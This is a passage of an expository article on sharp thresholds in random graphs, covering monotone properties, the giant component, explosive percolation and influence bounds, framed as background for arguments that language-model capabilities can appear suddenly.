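# Sharp thresholds in random graphs and their use in arguments about sudden language-model capabilities

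## Random graphs, monotone properties and what a threshold is

A random graph is a set of points, called vertices, in which a random rule decides which pairs are joined by links, called edges. Mathematicians have studied such graphs since the late 1950s, largely because of how abruptly they change as edges are added. A given structure is almost surely missing from a large random graph with few edges, but almost every such graph with somewhat more edges contains it. The density of edges at which this change happens is the threshold for that property, and there are now general theorems on when thresholds exist, how narrow they are and roughly where they lie.

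Some researchers have applied these theorems to language models. They treat a model's skills as parts of a random graph and argue that a capability can appear suddenly for the same reason that a structure does in a growing network. The definitions matter because the strength of this argument depends on what the theorems assume and exactly what they show to be sudden.

### Building a random graph

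The standard random graph model, G(n,p), has n labelled vertices and N = n(n−1)/2 possible edges, each present with probability p independently of the others. A particular graph with m edges therefore has probability p^m (1−p)^(N−m). In an example from the lecture notes *Percolation on Finite Graphs* (Krivelevich and Markbreit, 2026), there are four vertices and p = 1/3, so any given graph with four of the six possible edges has probability (1/3)^4 (2/3)^2, about half a percent. The interesting cases have large n and a p that shrinks as n grows. With p = c/n, for instance, each vertex has about c edges on average.

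A closely related model, G(n,m), picks uniformly among all graphs with n vertices and exactly m edges. The random graph process starts with no edges and adds one at each step, chosen uniformly from those still missing, until the graph is complete. After m steps the result is a G(n,m). Perkins (2024), in *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures*, describes a way to construct all of these together. Each possible edge gets an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1, and the graph at p contains the edges whose number is at most p. As p rises from 0 to 1, edges are added and never removed, the graph at each p is a G(n,p), and the order in which the edges arrive is the random graph process.

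The two models differ slightly. With p = m/N, G(n,p) has m edges on average, but a large graph usually has only a tiny chance of having exactly m. For most purposes this difference does not matter. Krivelevich and Markbreit show that, for properties that adding edges cannot destroy, the probability in G(n,p) is at least about half the probability in G(n,m) once m is large. So if G(n,p) almost surely lacks such a property, G(n,m) does too.

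The independent-edge model goes back to Gilbert (1959), in *Random Graphs*, but the theory of thresholds began with the fixed-edge version. Erdős and Rényi (1960), in *On the Evolution of Random Graphs*, mention independent edges only as a "third possible point of view", almost equivalent in most cases. They had already shown that a random graph becomes connected at about (n log n)/2 edges, and they set out to follow its whole growth and find the point at which each structure appears. They hoped this growth might serve as a simplified model of railway, road or electricity networks, perhaps even of living matter. They also warned that anyone describing a real network should replace the assumption that all connections are equally likely with a more realistic one, and this warning applies to every later use of the model in another field.

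### Monotone properties

A graph property is monotone if adding edges can never destroy it. Containing a triangle and being connected are both monotone. Planarity, which means that the graph can be drawn without edges crossing, is not monotone. Adding edges can destroy planarity but never create it, so non-planarity is monotone. Neither having an odd number of edges nor having an even number is monotone, because each added edge changes the parity. Mathematicians usually exclude trivial properties by assuming that the empty graph lacks the property and the complete graph has it.

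These definitions extend from graphs to any finite set of N elements. A random subset includes each element independently with probability p, and a monotone property is a family of subsets in which enlarging a member always gives another member. *A Proof of the Kahn-Kalai Conjecture* (Park and Pham, 2022) uses this setting. For G(n,p), the elements are the possible edges. They could also be coin tosses, with the heads as the random subset, or voters in a two-candidate election, where monotonicity means that gaining a vote never turns a candidate's win into a loss.

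Let f(p) be the probability that the random graph, or random subset, has the property. It is the sum of p^m (1−p)^(N−m) over all graphs with the property, where m is the number of edges in each graph. This sum is a polynomial in p, so f is continuous, and f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. The function f is also strictly increasing. In the construction with random numbers, raising p to a larger value p′ only adds edges, so f cannot fall. With positive probability, all the random numbers lie between p and p′, in which case the graph goes from empty to complete and gains the property. So f equals 1/2 at exactly one value of p, which is the threshold p_c of the property.

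A graph on three vertices is connected when at least two of its three possible edges are present, so the probability that it is connected is f(p) = 3p² − 2p³. This probability is 10% at p = 0.196, 50% at p = 0.5 and 90% at p = 0.804. For a million vertices, f is still a polynomial, though a far longer one, so it has no jumps.

### Why every monotone property has a threshold

Erdős and Rényi defined thresholds by orders of magnitude. In terms of p, a function p\*(n) is a threshold for a property if the probability of the property tends to 0 whenever p/p\* tends to 0, and tends to 1 whenever p/p\* tends to infinity. Constant factors make no difference, so if 1/n is a threshold, 5/n is too. Erdős and Rényi found thresholds for many properties, one at a time. In 1987 Béla Bollobás and Andrew Thomason proved that every nontrivial monotone property has a threshold, and that p_c is always one.

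Their original proof relied on the Kruskal–Katona theorem, a result about how many smaller sets a family of sets of given size must contain. Perkins gives a much shorter argument that uses only monotonicity and independence. Take k independent copies of G(n,p) on the same vertices and lay them on top of one another, keeping every edge that occurs in at least one copy. An edge is missing from the union only if all k copies lack it, which has probability (1−p)^k. So the union is itself a random graph of the same kind, with edge probability p′ = 1 − (1−p)^k, and p′ is at most kp. Now suppose that the union lacks the property. Then every copy must lack it, because the union contains all the edges of each copy and would have inherited the property from any copy that had it. Since the copies are independent,

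1 − f(kp) ≤ 1 − f(p′) ≤ (1 − f(p))^k.

The rest is substitution. With p = p_c, the chance that the property is still absent at k times the threshold is at most 1/2^k; at ten times the threshold the property holds with probability above 99.9%. With p = p_c/k, the inequality becomes 1/2 ≤ (1 − f(p_c/k))^k, so f(p_c/k) is at most 1 − 2^(−1/k). At a tenth of the threshold that is 6.7%, and it shrinks to 0 as k grows. (If k times p_c exceeds 1 there is nothing to prove in the upward direction.)

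The threshold window is the range of p over which f rises from 10% to 90%. Using the argument with k = 4 upwards and k = 7 downwards shows that this window lies between p_c/7 and 4p_c for every monotone property.

This general result allows a window from p_c/7 to 4p_c, which need not be narrow. For example, the property that the edge between vertices 1 and 2 is present is monotone, and its f(p) = p is a straight line. The threshold is 1/2, and the window runs from 0.1 to 0.9. This property is called a dictatorship, by analogy with an election decided by one voter. It shows that a property can have a threshold without appearing suddenly.

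### Finding a threshold by counting

The overlay argument does not show where p_c lies. To find it for a specific structure, the usual first attempt is to count copies. For example, K4, the complete graph on four vertices, has six edges. Let X be the number of copies of K4 in G(n,p). There are about n⁴/24 ways to choose four vertices, and each choice gives a K4 with probability p⁶, so the expected value of X is about n⁴p⁶/24.

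By the union bound, the chance that the graph contains at least one copy of K4 is at most the sum of the chances of the individual copies, which equals the expected number of copies. That number is of constant order when p is about n^(−2/3). If p is much smaller, the expected number tends to 0, and so does the chance of finding any K4. This argument is called the first-moment method.

A large expected count does not prove that the count X is likely to be positive. Park (2023), in *Threshold phenomena for random discrete structures*, compares this to a lottery with a prize of 10^1000 dollars and a winning chance of 10^(−100). The average payout is 10^900 dollars, but practically nobody wins. One must also show that X is likely to be close to its average, which the second-moment method does using the variance.

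The variance of X is a sum over pairs of four-vertex sets. Two sets with at most one vertex in common have no possible edge in common either, so they are independent and contribute nothing. A pair that shares two vertices spans six vertices and needs eleven edges, and all such pairs together contribute at most about n⁶p¹¹. Pairs that share three vertices contribute about n⁵p⁹, and each set paired with itself contributes about n⁴p⁶ in total. Divide by the square of the mean, which is of order n⁸p¹², and what remains is

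1/(n²p) + 1/(n³p³) + 1/(n⁴p⁶),

up to constants. The three denominators are, again up to constants, the expected numbers of edges, triangles and copies of K4. All three tend to infinity when p is much larger than n^(−2/3). By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, the chance that X = 0 is at most the variance divided by the squared mean, and this now tends to 0. So the threshold for K4 is n^(−2/3).

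Erdős and Rényi had proved the same result in 1960, also with Chebyshev's inequality, and stated it as about n^(4/3) edges. They compared such figures with the number of edges that guarantees the structure however the edges are arranged, which is known from a theorem of Paul Turán. With 1,000 vertices, a random graph has an even chance of containing a K4 at roughly 8,000 edges, but it is possible to build a graph with about 333,000 edges that doesn't contain one.

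The lottery problem occurs in graphs. Friedgut, Kahn and Shikhelman (2013), in *Thresholds and expectation-thresholds of monotone properties with small minterms*, consider a K4 with a tail, meaning a fifth vertex joined to one of the four. The expected number of copies is of order n⁵p⁷, which becomes large once p passes n^(−5/7), well below the K4 threshold of n^(−2/3). But a graph without a K4 cannot contain a K4 with a tail. Take n = 10^12 and let p be half of n^(−2/3). The average number of tailed copies is then about 13, but the chance of finding one is below 1 in 1,500, because K4s rarely appear and each one that does has about 20,000 tails. Bollobás proved that, for any fixed graph, the expected count of its densest part, the one with the most edges per vertex, determines the threshold.

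### Sharp and coarse thresholds

At p = c·n^(−2/3) the expected number of K4s is close to c⁶/24. Friedgut and colleagues note that for graphs like this one the count is approximately Poisson, the distribution that describes rare independent events. The probability of at least one K4 is then about 1 − e^(−c⁶/24), which reaches 10% at c = 1.17, 50% at c = 1.60 and 90% at c = 1.95. The window is therefore about half as wide as p_c, and this ratio approaches a constant as n grows. A threshold whose window stays comparable in width to p_c is called coarse.

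Friedgut and colleagues also prove, without approximation, that if every minimal set with the property has at most k elements, halving p divides the probability by at most 2^k. A K4 has six edges, so at half the threshold the chance of finding one is at least 1/128 for every n. The thresholds for K4 and the triangle are both coarse for this reason.

A threshold is sharp if the window's width, divided by p_c, tends to 0 as the size grows. Equivalently, the probability tends to 0 at any fixed percentage below p_c, even 1%, and to 1 at any fixed percentage above it. The simplest example in Perkins is a toss of N coins, each with probability p of heads, where the property is that at least a third come up heads. The threshold is close to p = 1/3, and the window has width of order 1/√N. By the normal approximation, the window's width is about 36% of p_c for 100 coins, 3.6% for 10,000 and 0.36%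 for a million.

With 100 coins, the sharp threshold has a window of 36% of p_c and the coarse threshold of K4 has one of about 49%, so the two curves look similar. They differ in how they behave as the size grows, which no single curve can show because each is a smooth polynomial. Sharpness is defined for a sequence of properties, one for each size, so measuring f at only one size, however finely, cannot establish whether the threshold is sharp.

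How sudden a transition looks also depends on the scale. With a billion vertices, the window for K4 is less than a millionth wide, so the transition looks vertical on an axis from 0 to 1, but only because p_c itself is about a millionth. Plotted against p/p_c, it has the same gentle slope as before. The Bollobás–Thomason theorem alone implies that any monotone property whose p_c tends to 0 appears to jump on the absolute scale. Sharpness is a stronger condition, which requires the window to become narrow relative to p_c.

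A property can have a sharp threshold even when the quantity behind it changes gradually. In the coin example, the expected share of heads is p, so it rises in a straight line through 1/3. The probability that the share reaches a third changes suddenly at that point because a third is the chosen cutoff. If the cutoff were a half, the sharp threshold would be at 1/2. Showing that a quantity itself changes suddenly requires separate theorems.

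### What the later theorems add

Perkins divides the work on a given property into finding p_c, at least to its order of magnitude, deciding whether the threshold is sharp or coarse, and measuring the width of the window. Solving one of these problems can leave the others open, as 3-colourability shows. A graph is 3-colourable if its vertices can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Failing to be 3-colourable is a monotone property. With p = c/n, a random graph is almost surely 3-colourable when c is below 1 and almost surely not when c is above 5.42. The second bound comes from a first-moment count. The graph has about cn/2 edges, so each of the 3^n possible colourings is valid with probability at most (2/3)^(cn/2), and the product of these two quantities tends to 0 when c is above 5.42. The threshold is therefore of order 1/n, but it is still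 unknown whether a single constant separates the two cases. Perkins calls this the only open problem left from the 1960 paper.

The general theorems address whether thresholds exist, how wide they are and where they lie. Bollobás and Thomason proved that monotone properties have thresholds. Work on width came next. As Akhmejanova and Kupavskii (2026) summarise in *Between the Semi-Random Process and G(n,p)*, Ehud Friedgut and Gil Kalai showed that symmetric properties have sharp thresholds when p_c does not shrink too fast, and Friedgut then gave a general criterion for telling coarse thresholds from sharp ones. On location, Park and Pham proved a conjecture of Jeff Kahn and Kalai that places p_c within a logarithmic factor of a simpler quantity based on expected counts. Their theorem does not determine whether the threshold is sharp. The best-known change in a random graph is the appearance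 near p = 1/n of a giant component, which contains a fixed share of all the vertices. This change was understood long before the general results, and it involves a quantity, the share of vertices in the largest component, as well as a property.

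## How the giant component appears

A component of a graph is a set of vertices that can all reach one another along edges, with no edge leading out of the set. A random graph with few edges consists of many tiny components. In *The Giant Component*, Spencer reports a typical computer run on a million vertices. After 400,000 random edges the largest component had 168 vertices, and after 600,000 it had 309,433. The mean degree c passes 1 at 500,000 edges.

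In the limit of large n, the share of vertices in the largest component is a continuous function of c, although the change looks like a jump. One can find this share by exploring a single component.

### Exploring a component vertex by vertex

When p = c/n, we can find the component of a vertex v by listing its neighbours, then their new neighbours, and so on until no new vertices turn up. Each of the other n − 1 vertices is a neighbour of v with probability c/n, so for large n the number of neighbours is nearly Poisson with mean c, and it equals k with probability close to e^(−c) c^k/k!. While the search has reached only a tiny share of the graph, each vertex it finds also has a nearly Poisson number of new neighbours, with the same mean. The search therefore grows much like a branching process, a family tree in which every person independently has a Poisson number of children.

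Francis Galton posed the question behind it in 1873, when he asked how many surnames in a population would eventually die out, and Henry Watson took up the problem. Let z be the probability that a family dies out. With k children, this happens if all k of their lines die out, which has probability z^k. Averaging over k gives z = e^(−c(1−z)), and in terms of the survival probability g = 1 − z this becomes

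g = 1 − e^(−cg).

The value g = 0 always solves this equation. Galton and Watson noticed only the corresponding solution in their own problem and wrongly concluded that every family dies out. The right-hand side, plotted against g, is a curve that starts at 0 with slope c and bends downwards. If c is at most 1, the curve meets the diagonal only at g = 0. If c is above 1, it crosses the diagonal again at a positive value of g, which is the true survival probability.

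Once a search in a finite graph has found a share δ of the vertices, each newly found vertex has on average only c(1 − δ) new neighbours, so the search slows down and eventually stops. Spencer calls this effect "ecological limitation". It matters only after the search has covered a positive share of the graph. For c above 1, searches from a share 1 − g of the vertices therefore end early, in small components, while searches from the remaining share g reach a size proportional to n.

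These vertices might still lie in two or more large components. If two components each held a share δ of the vertices, the next random edge would join them with probability about 2δ². For δ = 1%, they would merge after 5,000 edges on average, which is a negligible part of the process in a graph of a billion vertices. Two large components would therefore be highly unstable, but Spencer points out that this does not prove they cannot coexist. There are many proofs that the giant component is unique, but he knows of none that is both simple and rigorous.

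The giant component therefore contains about gn vertices. There is a quick way to check the equation. A vertex lies outside the giant component when it has no edge to any of the gn vertices inside, which has probability about (1 − c/n)^(gn), or e^(−cg), and this must equal 1 − g. Solving the equation numerically gives these values:

| Mean degree c | Share of vertices in the giant component, g |
|---|---|
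| 1 or less | 0 |
| 1.01 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 0.18 |
| 1.2 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.94 |

Spencer's run had c = 1.2 at 600,000 edges. For that value, the equation predicts a giant component of about 313,700 vertices, which is within 2% of the size he found.

At c = 3 about 6% of the vertices are still outside the giant component, and most of these have no edges. Erdős and Rényi showed that an isolated tree of k vertices has a probability of about e^(−kx) of staying isolated while the mean degree rises by x, however long it has already been isolated. The giant component therefore absorbs larger trees sooner and single vertices last, so the graph becomes connected only when the mean degree reaches about ln n.

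### The double jump

Erdős and Rényi described the transition by the number of vertices in the largest component, and not by its share. The branching process explains what they found. The probability that a family has exactly k members in total is e^(−ck) (ck)^(k−1)/k!. For large k this is close to

k^(−3/2) e^(−ak) / (c√(2π)), where a = c − 1 − ln c.

The number a is positive for every c except c = 1, where it is 0.

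For c below 1, the exponential factor makes large components extremely rare. A graph on n vertices is expected to have no component much larger than (ln n)/a, and Erdős and Rényi proved that the largest component has this order. The factor 1/a is about 5 at c = 0.5 and 187 at c = 0.9, and tends to infinity as c approaches 1. Erdős and Rényi remarked that this growth suggests a larger component at c = 1.

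At c = 1 the exponential factor disappears, and the probability that a family has k or more members falls only as 0.8/√k. Spencer uses this in a heuristic argument that the largest component has order n^(2/3). The expected number of vertices in components of size at least K·n^(2/3) is at most about 0.8·n^(2/3)/√K. Each such component contributes at least K·n^(2/3) vertices, so the probability that one exists is at most about 0.8/K^(3/2), or 2.5% for K = 10. When K is a small constant, the same estimate suggests that there are many such components.

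As c passes 1, the size of the largest component goes from order log n to order n^(2/3) at c = 1, and then to order n. Ignoring constants, these are 14, 10,000 and 1,000,000 for a million vertices. Erdős and Rényi called this double "jump" "one of the most striking facts concerning random graphs". At c = 1, the largest component contains about n^(−1/3) of the vertices, which is 1% for a million vertices and 0.1% for a billion. This share tends to 0 as n grows, as it does for c < 1.

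### Inside the critical window

Erdős and Rényi claimed that the largest component has on the order of n^(2/3) vertices whenever the number of edges divided by n/2 tends to 1. Bollobás disproved this in *The Evolution of Random Graphs* (1984). If a random graph has n/2 + s edges, where s is small compared with n but at least about n^(2/3)√(ln n), its largest component has about 4s vertices, which can be far more than n^(2/3). For example, in a graph with a billion vertices, n^(2/3) is one million. With 510 million edges, only 2% above n/2, the giant component has about 39 million vertices.

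Bollobás also explained why a single component takes over. He proved that, from shortly after n/2 edges, a random graph process almost surely never has a component with between half of n^(2/3) and n^(2/3) vertices, at least until the giant component is well established. Two components below this gap have fewer than n^(2/3) vertices in total, so they are still below it after they merge. Small components can therefore become part of a large one only by joining one that already exists, and the existing large components soon merge.

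To see the change happen gradually, one has to magnify the region around c = 1. Spencer credits Bollobás and Tomasz Łuczak with finding the right scale, which is

p = 1/n + t·n^(−4/3),

where t can be any fixed number, positive or negative. This region is known as the critical window. An increase of one in t adds about n^(2/3)/2 edges and raises p by a fraction n^(−1/3) of its critical value, which is 1% for a million vertices.

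Inside the window, the component sizes remain random however large the graph is. Aldous (1997), in *Brownian Excursions, Critical Random Graphs and the Multiplicative Coalescent*, found their joint distribution. Divided by n^(2/3), the sizes behave like the lengths of the excursions of a Brownian motion that reflects at zero and has drift t − s at time s. An excursion is a stretch between successive visits to zero. Increasing t makes the upward drift last longer, so the longest excursions tend to grow.

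Aldous also described how the components merge, which follows from counting edges. Two components with x·n^(2/3) and y·n^(2/3) vertices have xy·n^(4/3) possible edges between them. A small increase dt in t adds each of these edges with probability dt·n^(−4/3), so the two components merge with probability xy·dt. Doubling the size of both components makes them merge four times as fast, which is why the largest ones tend to merge first.

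Spencer illustrates this with a run on 100,000 vertices. At t = −4 the largest component had about 300 vertices. At t = 2 the five largest had roughly 2,500, 1,900, 1,100, 1,000 and 700. By t = 3, about 1,100 edges later, these five and some smaller ones had merged into a component of about 9,100 vertices, and the next largest had fewer than 500. According to Spencer, Łuczak showed that the last time one component overtakes another as the largest is also within the critical window.

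Simulations can miss this competition if they record the graph at too few moments. *The Birth of the Giant Component*, by Janson, Knuth and colleagues, began with a rumour about simulations by students of Richard Karp in 1988. A component is complex if it has more edges than vertices, and reportedly no run had ever produced two complex components at once. If that were almost always true, the first complex component would be certain to become the giant, and the theory would be much simpler. Janson and colleagues proved that the probability of never having two at once tends to 5π/18, or about 0.873, so rivals appear in roughly one run in eight. The students had recorded the graphs only at certain fixed numbers of edges. At exactly n/2 edges, the probability of at most one complex component is 0.9957, so rivals are rarely present at that point.

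### A continuous share and its sharp thresholds

To see what g does near c = 1, solve its equation for c instead:

c = −ln(1 − g)/g = 1 + g/2 + g²/3 + …

As g shrinks to 0, c tends to 1, so g takes every small positive value just above c = 1. The expansion also shows that c − 1 is about g/2, so g is about 2(c − 1). The graph of g stays at zero up to c = 1 and then rises with slope 2, so it has a corner there but no jump. Each additional edge raises the mean degree by 2/n and so adds about four vertices to the giant component, which agrees with Bollobás's figure of 4s. The slope then falls, reaching 0.65 by c = 1.5.

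Now fix a fraction e between 0 and 1 and consider the property that some component contains at least a share e of the vertices. This property is monotone, because an added edge can merge components but never split them. Its threshold is where g reaches e, at

c = −ln(1 − e)/e.

This gives a mean degree of 1.05 for e = 10%, 1.39 for 50% and 2.56 for 90%.

Each of these thresholds is sharp. Bollobás proved that, for fixed c above 1, the size of the giant component almost surely differs from gn by little more than √n·ln n, so the random variation in its share tends to 0 as n grows. If c is slightly below the threshold, g is below e, and in a large graph the actual share is almost surely below e as well. If c is slightly above the threshold, g is above e, and the property almost surely holds.

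With a million vertices and e = 50%, a normal approximation shows the probability that some component holds at least half the vertices rising from 10% to 90% as the mean degree c goes from about 1.384 to 1.389. That window is about 0.4% of the threshold. Over the same range, the typical share in the largest component rises only from 49.8% to 50.2%. As in the coin example, the abruptness comes from the chosen cutoff, since nothing special happens to the graph at c = 1.39.

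A single sharp threshold of this kind therefore cannot show whether the share itself jumps, but comparing the thresholds for several cutoffs can. If the share jumped from 0 to 60%, all cutoffs below 60% would have the same threshold. In the ordinary random graph, the thresholds for 10% and 50% differ by about a third, and this gap does not shrink as n grows.

Some properties switch at c = 1 without anyone choosing a cutoff. Erdős and Rényi showed that a random graph is almost surely planar when c is below 1 and almost surely non-planar when c is above 1, so non-planarity has a sharp threshold where the giant component appears. At c = 1, when the graph has n/2 edges, it is still very likely to be planar, and Janson and colleagues put the limiting probability between 0.987 and 0.9998.

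### Explosive percolation

Percolation theory studies when randomly placed links join most of a network into one connected piece. For several years, researchers in the field seemed to have found a simple random process in which the largest piece's share of the network jumped.

At a workshop in 2000, Dimitris Achlioptas proposed a variant of the random graph process in which each step offers two random edges and a rule picks one to add. He asked whether a rule could delay the giant component. Tom Bohman and Alan Frieze soon showed that one could. Their rule was closely related to a simple one that takes the first edge if it joins two isolated vertices and otherwise takes the second. With their rule, the graph still had no giant component at 0.535n edges, where the ordinary process would already have one.

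The product rule compares two candidate edges by multiplying the sizes of the two components that each edge would join, and it adds the edge with the smaller product. This delays mergers between large components. In Spencer's account of the simulations, the giant component appears only at a mean degree of about 1.77, and its share of the vertices then seems to jump from 0 to about 0.6.

In 2009 Achlioptas, Raissa D'Souza and Spencer conjectured that this was a true jump, which they called explosive percolation. Their simulations suggested that the largest component grows from at most √n vertices to at least n/2 within 2n^(2/3) steps. With a million vertices, it would grow from at most 1,000 vertices to at least 500,000 within 20,000 steps, after about 885,000 edges in all. Spencer stressed in his survey that there was no mathematical proof.

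The conjecture was false. Riordan and Warnke (2011), in *Achlioptas process phase transitions are continuous*, proved that no rule of this kind can produce a jump. Their theorem covers every process that draws a fixed number ℓ of random vertices at each step and adds at least one edge among them whenever they all lie in different components. Choosing between two candidate edges is the case ℓ = 4. The rule may use any information about the graph so far. For any such process, the probability that the largest component grows from a vanishing share of the vertices to a fixed share δ within a vanishing fraction of n steps tends to 0.

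The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that such a jump to δn vertices ends at step m. Choose a component size k and look at the graph δn/(ℓ²k) steps earlier. The few edges added after that point can bring at most δn/2 vertices into the giant from components smaller than k, so at least δn/2 vertices must already be in components of size k or more.

Most of these components cannot be much larger than k. Suppose δn/4 vertices were in components of size at least Bk, where B is a large constant. A fixed proportion of the following steps would draw all ℓ vertices from these components. Until one of them became giant, the ℓ vertices would usually be in different components, and the rule would have to merge two of those components. There are at most n/(Bk) such components, so a giant component would appear before the supposed jump began. So at least δn/4 vertices are in components with between k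 and Bk vertices.

But components of this size do not disappear quickly. In any one step, the chance of drawing a vertex from a particular component is at most ℓ times its size divided by n. At most about n/k steps remain, so a fixed proportion of these components survive untouched until step m. At least a fixed share β of the vertices is then in components with between k and Bk vertices. The same argument works for k = 1, B, B² and so on, and each choice gives a separate range of sizes containing at least βn vertices. More than 1/β such ranges would together contain more than n vertices, which is impossible because the graph has only n.

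A jump would need a large stock of medium-sized components that could merge almost at once. The review *Explosive Percolation* (2015) calls this stock a powder keg. The proof shows that no rule with a fixed number of choices can build one without leaving too many vertices in smaller components.

The simulations were misleading because a continuous transition can be extremely steep. Before the proof appeared, da Costa and colleagues (2010) studied a related rule in *"Explosive Percolation" Transition is Actually Continuous*. They calculated that just above the threshold, the giant component's share grows as the distance from the threshold raised to the power 0.0555. In the ordinary random graph this power is 1, so halving the distance halves the share. With a power of 0.0555, the distance must shrink by a factor of about 265,000 to halve the share, which no ordinary simulation would resolve.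 Riordan and Warnke regard this calculation as heuristic, partly because it assumes that the transition is continuous, but they agree with its conclusion.

Their theorem also allows a very steep rise. It guarantees that the climb to a share δ takes at least a fixed fraction of n steps, but the fraction the proof gives is tiny. They also could not show that the largest component under the product rule follows a definite curve as n grows, as it does in the ordinary process, and they left this as an open question.

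According to *Explosive Percolation*, Riordan and Warnke also found that a discontinuous transition becomes possible if the number of choices at each step grows with the size of the graph, however slowly. Growth like log(log n) is enough. For a billion vertices, log(log n) is only about 3, so at any size that a computer can handle, such a process would look much like one with a fixed number of choices, even though the two differ in the limit.

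Spencer describes another case, a version of the Potts model from physics. It multiplies the usual probability of each graph by q for every component, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. With q = 1 this is the ordinary random graph, and larger values of q make graphs with many components more likely. For q = 2.5 the critical value of pn is about 2.43. Very close to that value, the graph has either a giant component or only components of logarithmic size. Both outcomes have positive probability, and sizes in between almost never occur. The edges of this graph are not independent, because the effect of an edge on the probability depends on whether its two ends are already connected.

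## Why a large total influence makes a threshold sharp

The thresholds for a giant component of a given size are sharp because the size of the largest component hardly varies between large graphs with the same p. Most monotone properties have no such precise description, so the general theory uses the average number of edges whose addition or removal would change whether the graph has the property. If this number is large, a small rise in p takes the property from unlikely to likely, and the threshold window is narrow.

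### Pivotal edges and the slope of f

A possible edge of a random graph is pivotal if, given which other edges are present, the graph has the property with that edge and lacks it without. Otherwise, the other edges already guarantee the property or rule it out. Whether an edge is pivotal depends only on the other edges, so an absent edge can be pivotal too.

The influence of an edge is the probability that it is pivotal. The total influence I(p) is the sum of the influences of all N possible edges, which equals the expected number of pivotal edges. The same definitions work for the elements of any finite set. Grigory Margulis in 1974 and Lucio Russo in 1981 connected this quantity to f(p), the probability of the property. The Russo–Margulis lemma is

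f′(p) = I(p).

*Every monotone graph property has a sharp threshold* (Friedgut and Kalai, 1996) gives a very short proof that the slope of f is the sum of the influences. Let each edge i have its own probability p_i. The probability of the property is then A + p_i·I_i, where A is the probability that the other edges already guarantee the property and I_i is the influence of edge i. Neither A nor I_i depends on p_i, so the probability of the property is linear in p_i with slope I_i. Raising p raises all N edge probabilities together, so the slope of f is the sum of these N slopes.

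A random graph on three vertices is connected with probability f(p) = 3p² − 2p³, which has slope 6p(1−p). An edge is pivotal when exactly one of the other two is present, which has probability 2p(1−p). Summing over the three edges gives a total influence of 6p(1−p), which equals the slope.

Because f rises by 0.8 across the threshold window, the window's width is exactly 0.8 divided by the average of I(p) over it. A window of width 0.01 requires 80 pivotal edges on average.

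### A dictator, a majority and tribes

In a dictatorship, the deciding element is always pivotal and the others never are, so the total influence is 1 at every p. No property that holds with probability 1/2 at p = 1/2 has a smaller total influence there. Kahn, Kalai and Linial explain in *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions* (1988) that this follows from an older result about the N-dimensional cube, which gives the minimum number of edges between a set of corners of a given size and the rest of the cube.

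Suppose N voters, with N odd, each vote yes with probability p, and the property is a majority for yes. A voter is pivotal when the other N − 1 votes split evenly. At p = 1/2 the probability of an even split is about 0.80/√N, so the total influence is about 0.80√N. By the normal approximation, the window is about 1.28/√N wide. Friedgut and Kalai proved that no monotone property has a larger total influence at a given p than the property of having at least pN elements present. A threshold that stays away from 0 and 1 therefore cannot have a window narrower than order 1/√N.

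Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial devised a third example, called tribes, in their work on voting schemes. Divide the N elements into r tribes of m elements each. The property holds if at least one tribe is complete, so it is an OR of ANDs. A given tribe is complete with probability p^m, which gives

f(p) = 1 − (1 − p^m)^r.

An element is pivotal when the rest of its tribe is present and no other tribe is complete. This happens with probability p^(m−1)(1 − p^m)^(r−1). By the lemma, multiplying that probability by N = mr gives the derivative of f. The threshold is at 1/2 when there are about 2^m·ln 2 tribes, which for m = 10 means 710 tribes and 7,100 elements.

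| Property of about 7,100 elements | Influence of each element at p = 1/2 | Total influence at p = 1/2 | Threshold window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | 1 for one element, 0 for the rest | 1 | 0.80 |
| Tribes | 0.00098 | 6.9 | 0.15 |
| Majority | 0.0095 | 67 | 0.015 |

As N grows, the width of the tribes window shrinks only like 1.07/ln N. With 45,426 tribes of 16 elements each (about 727,000 elements), the window is still 0.094 wide, compared with 0.0015 for majority on the same number of elements.

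### How small can every influence be?

Ben-Or and Linial could not find a property with influences of smaller order than those of tribes, and they conjectured that none exists. Kahn and colleagues proved it. In the form that Kalai and Lifshitz (2025), in *On Shapley Values and Threshold Intervals*, give, the theorem concerns p = 1/2 and any property of N elements, monotone or not. At least one element has influence of at least

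C·f(1−f)·(ln N)/N,

where f is the probability of the property and C is an absolute constant. Averaging gives only a bound of order 1/N, and earlier attempts had improved this by no more than a constant factor. The extra logarithm is what makes general sharp-threshold theorems possible.

The proof uses Fourier analysis. Represent the property by a function that equals 1 when it holds and 0 otherwise. For each set S of elements there is a simple wave, which equals +1 when an even number of the elements in S are present and −1 when an odd number are. The function is a weighted sum of these waves. The squared weights of all the waves, leaving out the one for the empty set, add up to f(1−f), and the total influence is

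4 × the sum over S of (number of elements in S) × (squared weight of S).

A small total influence would therefore require most of the squared weight to be on small sets.

To rule this out, Kahn and colleagues examine how the function changes when one element switches between present and absent. This change is nonzero only when the element is pivotal, so for an element of influence t it is nonzero on a share t of all inputs. If t is small, the change is zero on almost all inputs. But a wave for a small set varies over the whole cube in the same simple pattern, and a few such waves cannot add up to zero on almost all inputs.

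A hypercontractive inequality, due to Bonami, Beckner and Gross, quantifies this. If a function takes only the values −1, 0 and 1 and is nonzero on a share t of inputs, its squared weights add up to t. The inequality implies that dividing the squared weight of each set S by 3 once for every element of S reduces the total to at most t^(3/2). When t = 1/10,000, at most 1% of the original total remains. Sets of one or two elements keep at least a ninth of their squared weight, so together they held at most 9% of the original total. Friedgut, in *KKL's influence on me*, credits the introduction of this inequality with shaping the whole study of functions of this kind.

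Suppose all N elements have the same influence t. If the total influence is more than ln N, the bound already holds, so assume it is at most ln N. Then t is at most (ln N)/N. Adding up the inequality over all elements shows that sets with at most a quarter of log₃ N elements have a vanishing share of the squared weight. Nearly all of f(1−f) must therefore be on larger sets, so by the formula for total influence, the total influence is at least about log₃ N × f(1−f), or 0.9·ln N × f(1−f).

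This covers only fair coins, but a threshold theorem must cover every p that the window might contain. *The influence of variables in product spaces* (1992), by Jean Bourgain, Kahn, Kalai, Yitzhak Katznelson and Linial, extends the result from fair coins to any random variables, including biased coins. Friedgut (2026) reports in *Small Influential Coalitions* that the 1992 paper's second theorem, about coalitions of many elements, is false as stated and that an example in that paper is a counterexample. The error does not affect the theorem on single elements, which sharp-threshold proofs use.

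Michel Talagrand proved a more precise bound for biased coins in 1994. In the summary by Bourgain and Kalai (1998), in *Threshold Intervals under Group Symmetries*, γ is the largest probability that any one element is both pivotal and present. Then, for a monotone property,

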